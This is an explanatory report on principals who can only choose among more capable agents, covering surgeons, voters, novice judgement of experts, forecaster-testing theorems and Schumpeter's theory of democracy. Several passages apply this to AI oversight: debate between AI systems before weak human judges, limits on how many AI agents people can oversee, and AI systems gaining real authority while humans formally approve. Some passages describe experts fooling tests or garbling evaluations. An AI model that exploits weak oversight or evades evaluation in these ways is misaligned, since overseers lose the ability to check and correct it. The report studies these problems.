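# Choosing Among Competing Agents as a Principal's Only Remaining Power

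## What is left to a principal who can only choose its agent?

When a person or group delegates, they authorize someone else to act or decide on their behalf. Economists and political scientists call the one who delegates the *principal* and the one who acts the *agent*, which can be a person, a firm or an AI system. Most principals control their agents by giving instructions, inspecting the work, and rewarding or dismissing them afterwards. Sometimes, though, the agents know so much more than the principal that instructions and inspection no longer help, and the principal can only choose which of several capable agents to trust. Voters choosing between governing elites are roughly in that position, and so are the customers of expert firms. AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately putting people in it, as judges between AI systems that know more than they do.

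If a patient who needs a stomach bypass can go to either of two surgeons, her choice may matter a lot. The trade article *Videotape review reveals flaws in tech credentialing* reports a study in which Birkmeyer and colleagues compared surgeons' ratings of one another's technical skill with the records of 10,343 patients. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of cases, against 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter, and more of them died (0.26% against 0.05%). A letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), warned that the link might not hold for other operations, since the technique for this one is fairly standard. For this operation at least, skill seems to vary a lot, and other surgeons can see it.

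A patient can't judge a surgeon's skill, though she probably cares about it. In a survey of US adults, *Relative Importance of Race, Sex, and Non-demographic Characteristics in Orthopaedic Surgeon Selection*, 82% rated surgical skill "most important". Patients mostly rely on somebody else's word. In a survey of 303 patients by Debkowska, Lynch and colleagues (2023), *What factors do patients consider when choosing a hand surgeon?*, most had found their surgeon through a referral from a doctor, a friend or a relative. Unlike most purchases, the choice is final once the operation is under way, which *Patient Perceptions and Preferences When Choosing a Surgeon* gives as a reason many people find the decision stressful.

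### What selection power leaves out

The patient has *selection power*, meaning that she decides which agent acts but has no say in what the agent then does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes Edmund Burke explaining the political version to his voters in Bristol. "You choose a member, indeed", he told them, but once chosen, the member belonged to Parliament rather than to Bristol and would follow his own judgement about the good of the nation.

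*Direction* means telling an agent what to do and being able to see whether the agent does it. Telling a decorator to paint the kitchen blue is direction, because anyone can recognise a blue wall. The patient can tell her surgeon to be careful, but that isn't direction, because she can't see whether he is.

A *veto* stops a particular act without putting another in its place. The patient can veto the operation until the anaesthetic takes effect. But that power is hard to use well if she doesn't know whether she needs the operation.

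*Sanction* means rewarding or punishing an agent for past conduct, here mainly by keeping or dismissing it. Voters sanction a government when they refuse it a second term. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012) defines A as accountable to B if A is obliged to act on B's behalf and B can punish or reward A for how that goes. By this definition, an agent whom the principal chooses once and never meets again is not accountable to that principal, however carefully the principal chose.

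Sanction and selection are easy to confuse because one ballot can do both. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, say re-election lets the public both screen and discipline its officials. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argues for keeping the two apart. If some candidates already want what the principal wants, she reasons, the principal does better to put its effort into finding one of them beforehand than into watching and punishing afterwards, especially when agents are hard to monitor and have to respond to unpredictable events. Her argument depends on there being candidates with a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, and a patient choosing between two names on a piece of paper may not have such candidates.

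The principal can choose only from the *menu*, the set of candidates or answers available, and someone else often draws it up. Debkowska's patients were most likely to rank either accepted insurance or the surgeon's credentials first, so an insurer's list can settle much of the choice before the patient starts thinking about it. If both surgeons on the list are poor, she can't get a good one however carefully she chooses.

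### Keeping the right to decide and losing control

The patient, the voter and the client all keep the last word, at least on paper, but this may not give them control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes the standard distinction in economics between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have the right to elect a company's directors, but in practice the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often approve whatever the divisions send up.

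Their model shows how this comes about. An agent looks into a set of possible projects and recommends one. The principal may overrule him, but to do so sensibly she has to find out what the projects would bring, and that costs her effort. Let E be the probability that she becomes informed and e the probability that the agent does. B is what her own favourite project would bring her, and α is the share of B that she can expect if the agent gets his favourite instead. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

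E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

With probability E the principal knows enough to pick for herself, and gets B. Otherwise she approves what the agent proposes, if he has found anything out. Approving is rational because at least one of the projects would do her serious harm and she can't tell which, so guessing would be worse than taking his suggestion as long as their interests overlap somewhat. She then has formal authority, but he has real authority.

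If E falls to zero, which is about where the patient stands, the expected gain shrinks to e·α·B. Aghion and Tirole's formulas give the same figure for a principal who has signed the right to decide over to the agent, so in this model an entirely uninformed principal gains nothing by keeping the right to overrule. Her gain still depends on e and α, roughly the agent's competence and the agreement between his aims and hers, and these vary with the agent she picks. Suppose B is 100 and she can choose between two agents, both with an e of 0.9, but one with an α of 0.7 and the other with an α of 0.4. Her expected gain is 63 with the first agent, 36 with the second, and 49.5 if she draws lots between them. The power to choose is therefore worth at most 13.5 to her, and only if she can tell the two apart. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, though they mention recruitment in passing as one way to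 raise it.

The right to overrule is sometimes worth more than this. Aghion and Tirole note that their result follows from how they set up the payoffs. In a variant where the agent can prove that a project is harmless, even an ignorant principal can refuse to approve any project until he does so. Her veto then gets her some information, provided she can check the proof.

A principal who could understand the work may also lose real authority over it for lack of time. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons real authority passes to subordinates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the related question of how many AI agents one human expert can reliably oversee before fatigue and errors set in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an approval step protects little unless the reviewers have adequate information, competence, time and a real ability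 to say no. Taking authority back is also hard. Aghion and Tirole's examples are impeachment and the corporate takeover, which require so much money or effort that a principal will use them only when it discovers that the damage is large.

A principal who is neither ignorant nor overloaded can still lose control, because nobody can write a contract that covers every possible situation. Grossman and Hart (1986) study this problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assuming that both sides know the same things. They call the rights that a contract spells out specific rights. Everything it leaves open falls under the *residual rights of control*, which belong to the owner of the asset. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer and then learns that a further run would sell. If the contract doesn't mention a further run, the owner of the printing press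 decides whether to print it.

Expert agents tend to hold a great deal of this residual control, whether or not they own anything, because principals turn to them largely for situations the principals cannot foresee. A surgeon who finds something unexpected during an operation decides what to do about it, even if the patient understood every word of the consent form.

### Voters, customers and judges

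*Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, by Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, describes a basic design of representative government that has lasted two centuries. Citizens elect their rulers at regular intervals. Between elections they can freely criticise the government and make demands of it, but they cannot give it legally binding instructions. In the terms above, citizens have selection power and can sanction the government at the next election, but they lack direction, and the government holds almost all the residual rights. Manin and colleagues call this system a competitive oligarchy, a description they trace in part to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and they admit that nobody yet knows precisely why it should make governments act in the public's interest.

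Patients and people who hire a lawyer, a mechanic or a financial adviser often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the service they received was the one they needed. Economists call such services *credence goods*, and companies now buy them too when they buy AI systems to advise their managers. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) points out that the vendor trains certain values and priorities into the system before selling it. The buyer can adjust its prompts and workflows but cannot reset those values, so the choice of vendor partly settles which trade-offs stay open. Park compared versions of one model from before and after this training, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it. He adds that a system which draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off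 on the decisions.

A *weak judge* is a person or AI model that must choose between the claims of more capable systems. In the best-known proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer a question and argue, and a human picks the winner. An amateur at the board game Go cannot evaluate a professional's moves, but can make a fair guess at which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play each other. If argument works the same way, a judge could choose well without understanding the subject.

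| | Voters | Customers | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the principal chooses | A government | A supplier | An answer |
| Who chooses | A crowd | One person or firm | One person or AI model |
| How often | Every few years | At each purchase, which may come once in a lifetime | Once per question, over and over during training |
| What the chooser sees afterwards | Broad results, which also reflect luck and outside events | Their own result, but often not whether they needed the service | Often nothing that settles the question |
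| Who sets the menu | Parties and candidates | Firms, referring doctors, insurers | The debaters, who propose the answers |
| Whether the loser leaves | It gives up office, or stays out of it, and can run again | It loses the sale and stays in business | No, training adjusts it and it debates again |

Some of these differences limit the comparison. In a sizeable electorate, a single vote almost never decides the result. Each voter therefore has practically no power over who governs, even though the electorate as a whole may have it, and little reason to study the candidates. Aghion and Tirole find something similar in firms, where spreading the benefits of intervention over several owners weakens the case for any one of them to intervene. The electorate may also lack a single will. Manin and colleagues point out that a government can win office with one majority and then serve the interests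 of another. The winner also governs the people who voted against it.

A patient choosing between two surgeons decides the outcome, though only for herself. She can also reject both, which no citizen can do with a government short of emigrating. But she may need the operation only once, in which case the surgeon has no reason to worry that she will go elsewhere next time, unless other patients hear how she was treated.

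The debate judge is an exception, because the judge usually chooses an answer rather than a ruler. Winning one debate gives a system no right to decide the next question. Irving and colleagues also sketch a version for systems that act in the world, but it holds a separate debate over each action, so the judge still rules on one step at a time. This is much closer to supervision than anything a voter can do. The judge also has a sanction that no electorate has, since each verdict feeds back into training and changes the debaters, whereas a party that loses an election decides for itself what to learn from the loss. But if people come to act routinely on the winning answers, choosing an answer becomes more like choosing a ruler, and real authority passes to the debaters, just as Aghion and Tirole describe.

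Democracies already delegate a great deal to bodies that voters don't elect, such as central banks and constitutional courts. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because legislatures and electorates can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back, and that an agent far more capable than its principals would undermine the monitoring on which the rest depends. A principal in that position might still hold elections, sign contracts or name the winners of debates. Choosing may give it some control over its agents, if its choices get it better ones than drawing lots among the same candidates would. Otherwise, choosing would matter only because people accept an agent they picked more readily than one that simply took over.

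## Can a non-expert tell which expert to trust?

A principal usually knows much less than the candidates it chooses between, so it may be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its standard modern form. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. He has no opinions of his own on the subject, or none he trusts, and he can't become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to believe one of them rather than the other.

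Goldman was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman grants that the novice lacks the expert's reasons for her conclusion, but says the novice may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than her rival's. He lists five possible sources of evidence for this: the arguments the two experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, works through the same list and concludes that it fails novices in just those cases where they don't know whom to trust.

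### What a novice can go on

Suppose the two experts argue in front of the novice. Much of what they say will be *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements whose truth only people in the field can judge. The novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion. But he can notice whether each expert answers the other's arguments. If one expert offers a rebuttal to everything her opponent says, and the opponent never rebuts her, that is some sign that she knows more. Goldman puts less weight on speed and fluency, because coaching can produce both.

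Levy doubts that a novice can tell expertise from skill in debate. A rebuttal that convinces a layperson shows that the speaker knows the subject and argues well, but the same may be true of an industry's hired spokesman. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. This is partly an empirical question, and the AI debate experiments described later bear on it directly.

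The novice can also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that expert X accepts 80% of true claims in the field and 20% of false ones. Learning that X believes H should then multiply the novice's odds on H by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a second expert, Y, believes H as well, the novice should multiply again by

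P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached his view independently, this ratio is also 4, and the two experts together turn even odds into 16 to 1. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many disciples X has. The same holds if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

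If one expert listens to another's reasons, looks for flaws the other had missed and finds none, his agreement counts for something even though he didn't work in complete isolation. Goldman thinks novices can often assume that scientists check each other's reasoning at least this much, since they are supposed to criticise one another. He would not give creationists more credence than evolutionary biologists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

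Levy replies that only insiders can tell whether a consensus is independent enough. Scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust, and the healthy amount of deference varies by field. People who reject a scientific consensus often admit that it exists but attribute it to groupthink, and a novice has no easy way to check the charge.

Credentials and ratings are also the opinions of other experts, so they have the same weakness. Levy points out that both sides in long-running disputes have impressive credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the people who set out to cast doubt on climate science.

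It is often easier to find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise without distortion if companies mostly sponsor work on their more promising drugs, but it is large enough that a novice would be foolish to ignore it. Funding is weaker evidence of bias when both experts have something to gain. Levy notes that climate sceptics also accuse climate scientists, many of whom depend on grants for their salaries, of having a financial motive. The tobacco industry paid for real research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and it took expertise to see what was wrong with that. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field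 shares, because no expert in the field would stand out as biased.

Goldman expects the most from track records. Novices can count an expert's successes without being able to work out the answers themselves, because a claim that only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if the novice never learns how she does it. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see that it works again after the repair. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

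Levy accepts that this works for simple repairs, but he says that even there, new brake pads that work well show only that the mechanic can fit them. The driver still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing, which is the credence-good problem again. In policy disputes, the record is often unclear. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another estimated that it led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. Yet there is evidence that total mortality tends to fall during recessions. A novice can hardly judge experts' forecasts by the death toll of a past recession if the experts can't agree on what it was. Levy adds that when a record is clear, people have usually consulted it already and stopped arguing, so the disputes that last are mostly ones that a record can't settle.

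### Smallpox, duels and bets

On a pessimistic view, money buys expertise only for people who already know enough to recognise it. Louis XV of France died of smallpox on 10 May 1774, although he could call on some of the most respected doctors in Europe. In the same year Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer in Dorset, scratched the arms of his wife and two children and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox. Dairy farmers already knew that people who had had cowpox didn't catch smallpox. Jesty's family fell mildly ill, recovered and stayed free of smallpox for life, and two decades later Edward Jenner made the method famous. If the king had offered a fortune for such protection, he would have attracted many sellers of useless remedies and had no way of telling Jesty from them. His own doctors would probably have advised him against Jesty's method. Studying medicine first wouldn't have helped much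 either, because he would have had the same difficulty choosing a teacher.

Anyone can see whether a person has caught smallpox, so the king could have paid the sellers to treat volunteers and then waited for the next outbreak. The results would have given him a track record for each seller. He would have had to start years earlier and know how to run a fair trial, which itself takes some expertise. But he would have needed to know far less than a doctor who could explain why cowpox works.

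Contests and bets can help a non-expert decide which expert to trust. Sixteenth-century algebraists competed in public to solve each other's problems, and a spectator who couldn't find a solution might still be able to check one. A locksmith can show that a popular lock is insecure by opening it on video. A real expert should also win money from pretenders if they bet against each other often enough.

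You can even verify an ability you don't have. If you can't tell red from green, and a friend says that two balls that look identical to you are different colours, you can test whether your friend sees a difference. You show your friend a ball in each hand, put your hands behind your back, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. Then you show them again and ask whether you swapped. A friend who sees no difference has about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row. You can run this test because you know the answer each time you ask. Passing it proves only that your friend can tell the balls apart.

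Every contest has that limitation. The locksmith's video does little to help a customer choose a security adviser if burglars are more likely to come in through a window, and a customer who doesn't know where burglars come in can't design the right contest. Contests also give candidates a reason to get better at whatever they measure, which may not be what the customer needs.

Levy would abandon the problem of how novices can judge between experts. Experts who pass judgement on fields other than their own commit what philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. An expert on the evolution of viruses, for example, usually lacks the competence to say whether a lockdown's benefits outweighed its costs. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable when they do this, novices who judge between experts must be at least as unreliable. He agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's, but he thinks the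 criteria only extend trust from sources people already rely on to new ones. A person who trusts the major universities trusts the experts they employ. A climate sceptic may check credentials just as carefully, but ends up trusting worse experts because the sources they start from are worse. Levy would rather change what novices see, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers and sellers could no longer rely on personal reputation.

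Levy's case is strongest for public controversies in which somebody is paying to confuse the audience. He accepts that the criteria filter out some bad advice, so choosing an expert is not random. But if he is right, how well a principal chooses depends less on its own cleverness than on the institutions around it, such as those that collect and publish surgeons' results.

### Why a single forecaster can fool any test

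Economists and game theorists have studied a simpler version of the problem. Each day a forecaster tells a tester the probability of rain, and the tester, who knows nothing about the weather, then sees whether it rains. The researchers ask whether she can tell from this record if the forecaster knows anything.

The natural test is *calibration*, which checks whether it rained on about 40% of the days for which the forecaster said 40%, and likewise for every other percentage. But if it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and useless. Less regular weather makes ignorance only slightly harder to hide. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can stay calibrated whatever the weather, provided he chooses his forecasts partly at random.

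A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that if a test never rejects a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, it is possible to produce forecasts that pass it on every sequence of outcomes. Shmaya extended the result to practically every test that uses only the daily forecasts and the outcomes.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who tries to pass, and a player called Nature, who picks the process that produces the weather. If Nature had to reveal its process first, the forecaster could announce the true probabilities and pass. By the minimax theorem, roughly stated, a player who can randomise can guarantee himself as much without seeing his opponent's strategy as he could by seeing it. There must therefore be a random way of making forecasts that passes whatever process Nature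 has picked, and it requires no knowledge of the weather.

There are exceptions, but they require prior beliefs or knowledge that a novice may lack. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a tester who starts with suitable probabilities of her own can usually tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which the expert must name a date by which he will have learnt enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An uninformed expert can't cheat this test, but it works only for processes regular enough to be learnt from data, and the novice would have to know that the subject was of this kind.

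### What a second forecaster changes

In *On comparison of experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) ask what a tester should do after rejecting her only expert. She has to rely on someone else or on her own intuition, and she may have tested neither. Someone who has to act needs to know which of the available experts is better, and this is much easier to find out than whether a given expert is good.

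Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a test called *cross-calibration*. The tester looks separately at each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise when the other gives 30%, the actual frequency on those occasions can't match both, so at least one must fail. In the town where it rains every second day, suppose a rival correctly says 100% and 0% in turn. It always rains on the days when she says 100%, so the man who always says 50% is wrong about those days. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed forecaster passes with probability one whatever the others do. An ignorant one fails for all but a set of processes that is small in a technical, topological sense.

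Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) propose a simpler test in *Comparative Testing of Experts*. The tester multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what then happened, and prefers the forecaster with the larger product. They show that this identifies the informed forecaster, to any desired precision, within a fixed number of periods. The uninformed forecaster can avoid losing only if his forecasts are close to the true probabilities in nearly all periods, and then it matters less which forecaster the tester follows.

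An informed rival can expose ignorance that a tester could not detect from one expert's forecasts. Suppose that each night a hidden coin toss decides whether tomorrow's chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. An expert who knows nothing about the toss says 50% every day. To a tester who sees only his forecasts and the weather, his forecasts look right, because the rain follows the same pattern as tosses of a fair coin. Any test that passes people who tell the truth must therefore pass him too. Now add a rival who knows each night's toss and forecasts 90% or 10% to match. The tester can group the days by her forecasts and see that it rains on about 90% of the days in one group and 10% in the other, so 50% is wrong for both. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain their result in much the same way. With a single expert, a lottery over possible processes is equivalent to another single process, whose probabilities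 an ignorant expert can state. A second expert who knows which process the lottery picked lets the tester see the difference.

### How long a comparison takes

Suppose the true chance of some event is 70% each time, one forecaster always says 70%, and the other always says 50%. The tester starts with even odds on which of them is informed. Each time the event happens, her odds in favour of the first forecaster grow by a factor of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Each time it doesn't, they shrink by a factor of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average gain per outcome is

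0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or about 4.6, so she needs about 56 outcomes on average. That takes about two months with daily forecasts, but 224 years with elections held every four years. The test is unlikely to mislead her, since the chance that the 50% forecaster ever gets ahead by 100 to 1 is at most 1%.

The wait depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are. If the second forecaster said 65% instead of 50%, she would need about 820 outcomes, or more than two years of daily forecasts. In the nightly coin toss example, she would need only about 13.

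Even when a principal can compare two forecasters, she learns only which is better, and both may be wrong. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other 10%. Both are wrong, but a good comparison should eventually favour the one who says 60%. They also prove that no test can always rank the correct forecaster higher. For example, if two forecasters disagree on only a handful of days, the evidence may never show which one is correct.

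A comparison like this helps a principal only if the outcomes are visible, frequent and beyond the forecasters' control. A patient sees the result of one operation by one surgeon, so she has to rely on records that pool many patients. Voters see outcomes that the government helped to produce, and they never see what the opposition would have done. Frequency is easy to achieve with AI systems, since a tester can quickly put thousands of questions to two of them. But a weak judge needs help mainly with questions whose answers she can't check, so she can't score the systems on those.

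The candidates can also undermine the comparison. Feinberg and Stewart assume that forecasters don't coordinate their random choices, because false experts who did could act as a single forecaster and pass together. They add that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test offers no protection when every expert is forecasting strategically. Rivalry can also make an expert less honest. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, model two experts who care about their reputations. There is an equilibrium in which both report truthfully if they start with equal reputations, but an expert who starts ahead may deliberately misreport what she knows, because making the two harder to compare helps her keep her lead.

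### How much better than drawing lots?

*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that work on testing experts doesn't specify what anyone gains by finding out which experts are informed. A simple calculation gives a rough idea. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution and that they are independent of one another. The judge forms an impression of each of n candidates and picks the one who impresses her most. Let r be the correlation between her impressions and the candidates' real quality, and let m(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. A candidate who stands one standard deviation above average in her impressions is, on average, r standard deviations above average in quality. The winner's impression is m(n) standard deviations above average, so the expected gain over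 a random pick is

gain = r × m(n)

where the unit is one standard deviation of quality. For two candidates m(n) is 0.56, and for ten it is 1.54.

| Correlation r | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

If a judge's ratings correlate with the candidates' true quality at r = 0.5, the judge picks the better of two candidates two times out of three. Having more candidates can partly make up for poor judgement. A judge with an r of 0.2 and ten candidates does slightly better on average than one with an r of 0.5 and two. If r is zero, adding candidates doesn't help. The benefit of choosing also shrinks when the candidates are similar in quality. Choosing can't remove a flaw that all the candidates share, which matters a good deal for AI systems.

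The correlation can also be negative. The worst candidates may have worked hardest at sounding convincing, as Levy fears hired spokesmen have. In that case, a judge who goes by how candidates sound will do worse than one who picks at random, and adding more candidates will increase her loss.

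## What did Schumpeter think voters control?

Joseph Schumpeter thought that voters control who governs them and very little else. He thought they know too little about most policies to decide them, and that a democracy doesn't need them to. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he says democracy means only that people have "the opportunity of accepting or refusing the men who are to rule them". He bases this on the argument that voters have no common will for a government to carry out.

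### Why there is no popular will to carry out

Schumpeter wants to replace the theory he describes in his chapter *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*. It holds that there is a common good which any reasonable person can recognise, so the people share a will to achieve it and elect representatives to carry out that will. The theory also has room for experts, who serve the people much as a doctor serves a patient's wish to get well.

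Schumpeter replies that people disagree about ultimate values, and that argument can't settle such disagreements. Some Americans of his day wanted their country to arm itself and fight for what it thought right all over the world, while others wanted it to attend to its own problems. Even people who agree on a goal, such as health, may disagree about how to reach it, as they do about vaccination. He sees no reason to expect a common will without a common good to draw individual wills together.

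Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, says everyone agrees that this classical doctrine is largely mythical, a mixture of Rousseau and Bentham. But he points out that Schumpeter soon turns to a more realistic version, in which the people's will is whatever citizens' actual opinions add up to.

Schumpeter argues against this version that political decisions might not match what people want even if every citizen had clear and rational opinions. His example is Napoleon's settlement with the Catholic Church in 1801 and 1802, which allowed religious worship but upheld the authority of the state. He thinks the settlement was close to what the French wanted, but doubts that a democracy could have reached it, because neither the Church's enemies nor its supporters could have compromised that far. They could accept it only because Napoleon imposed it.

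He also argues that most citizens have no clear opinions on national questions. People are fairly rational about things they deal with every day, because they feel the results, as when a shopper buys bad food. But Schumpeter thinks the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, where every mistake has immediate consequences and everyone can see who made it. The voter belongs to what he calls an unworkable committee, the whole nation, and bears almost no responsibility for what it decides.

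Schumpeter thinks more information wouldn't help much. A lawyer who reads the papers for a case with great care still reads the political news carelessly. Voters respond promptly when a policy would bring them money, but he thinks this makes them biased judges of the policy, and often poor judges of their own long-run interests. He adds that politicians and pressure groups manufacture many of voters' opinions.

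Ingham describes the evidence for these claims as personal impressions and armchair speculation. The argument from feedback is still plausible, since it would explain why the same person might choose food well and governments badly. It also fits the work on testing experts, where comparing them works only if results are visible and frequent.

### Competing for votes

Schumpeter proposes that if voters can't decide issues, choosing a government should be treated as their main task and the issues left to the people they choose. He defines the democratic method as an arrangement for making political decisions in which individuals gain the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". England meets this definition despite having a monarch, because the monarch in practice has to appoint the ministers whom parliament would elect. A country whose king can appoint and dismiss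 ministers as he likes doesn't meet it, however popular the king may be.

Schumpeter compares this struggle with competition between firms. He says that competition in both politics and business is hardly ever perfect but never completely absent. His definition of democracy rules out taking power by military force, but it has to allow the political equivalents of unfair and fraudulent trading, because otherwise no real country would qualify. Democracy therefore shades into autocracy. Everyone is free to compete for office in the same sense that everyone is free to start another textile mill, though few people have the means to do so.

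The comparison also explains why politicians do useful work. A manufacturer makes shoes to earn a profit, and people get shoes as a result. Schumpeter says politicians similarly compete for office, and laws and administration are by-products. He quotes a successful politician who said he dealt in votes just as businessmen dealt in oil.

However, even on Schumpeter's account, a market protects customers more than an election protects voters. He says that no advertisement can keep up the sales of a bad cigarette in the long run. Voters usually can't try out a policy easily, and its effects are harder to interpret than the taste of a cigarette. Schumpeter also doesn't claim that competition makes leaders do what voters want, and Ingham notes that no such claim appears in the passage comparing the two kinds of competition.

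Voters don't decide what they are offered either. Schumpeter says the initiative normally lies with the candidate, who makes a bid for office that voters accept or refuse. In 1879 William Gladstone, who had given up the leadership of the British Liberal Party years earlier, toured the country giving speeches that dwelt on Turkish atrocities. Several of the party's leaders disapproved, but when the Liberals won a huge victory, they had to take him back as leader. Voters clearly had a say, but they were responding to an offer Gladstone had made.

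Accepting a government includes being able to withdraw that acceptance later. Schumpeter says electorates normally have no control over their leaders except by refusing to re-elect them. Ingham notes that this could mean voters influence their leaders' conduct by threatening to dismiss them. He thinks it more likely means that voters control whether leaders stay in office but not what they do there, which in this report's terms would be selection power and little else.

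Schumpeter wants voters to leave their representatives alone between elections. Once they have elected someone, he writes, political action is "his business and not theirs". He would discourage formal instructions and the habit of bombarding members of parliament with letters and telegrams, which he calls political back-seat driving. Most people accept Burke's principle that voters shouldn't instruct their representative, but according to Schumpeter few notice that this means giving up the idea that the people rule.

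### What has to be in place for it to work

Schumpeter thinks competition for votes may not pick good rulers, because the qualities that make a good candidate aren't necessarily those that make a good administrator. Elections may even work against the people who would govern best. That would be a case of the negative correlation described earlier, in which choosing is worse than drawing lots. Keeping office also takes up much of a leader's time and encourages a short-term view. He compares a prime minister to a rider so busy staying in the saddle that he can't plan where to go.

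On the other hand, he points out that winning office takes some force of character and skill in handling people, which are also useful in government. The generals of the Roman republic were elected politicians, and although some of them caused disasters, he thinks they did remarkably well on the whole. Other ways of choosing rulers have similar faults, since a courtier may put just as much energy into winning the king's favour. Schumpeter concludes that neither general argument nor the historical record settles the matter, and that success must depend on circumstances.

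Schumpeter considers the democratic method successful if it keeps going without forcing people to resort to undemocratic methods and deals with problems in a way that all politically important interests find acceptable in the long run. He gives four conditions for this success in large industrial countries.

- The politicians have to be good enough. Voters can choose only from those who offer themselves for election, and political life may repel able people. Schumpeter thinks the only effective guarantee so far has been a social class that goes into politics as a matter of course, as in England. He describes the politicians of Weimar Germany as honest and conscientious but mostly below par, because able people went into other careers.
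- The range of political decision must not be too wide. A parliament can decide whether to have a criminal code, and can settle a few large questions about what should count as a crime. For the rest, he says, it has to accept the specialists' advice. The state may still do a great deal, provided that much of it stays out of the electoral contest, as judges do and as the Bank of England did until 1914.
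- The government needs a well-trained civil service with a strong sense of duty. It has to be independent enough to guide ministers, and if necessary to instruct them.
- Politicians and voters need self-control. Voters must resist crooks and cranks and tolerate opinions they dislike, and the opposition must not try to embarrass the government at every opportunity.

Schumpeter expects the democratic method to work badly when a country divides into hostile camps over its basic institutions, and he says it may stop working altogether when people refuse to compromise.

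These conditions are hard to test, because Schumpeter gives no measure of how good politicians have to be or how wide a range is too wide. They also limit how much of a democracy's competence can be credited to elections, since on his own account it depends partly on the quality of institutions that voters don't select. A minister who has to follow the advice of specialists and officials keeps formal authority over the criminal code, but much of the real authority belongs to those advisers, whom the voters never chose. The minister may be no better at judging them than a patient is at judging a surgeon.

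### Might the people rule after all?

The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that Schumpeter has to assume a common will and a common good even as he denies them. Some of Schumpeter's examples support this. He praises Napoleon's settlement for giving the French what they wanted, which assumes that they wanted something, and he judges success by whether the main interests in a country find the results acceptable. The contradiction is less stark on Ingham's reading, in which Schumpeter accepts that a popular will sometimes exists but holds that it is often missing and that, when it does exist, politicians have usually shaped it.

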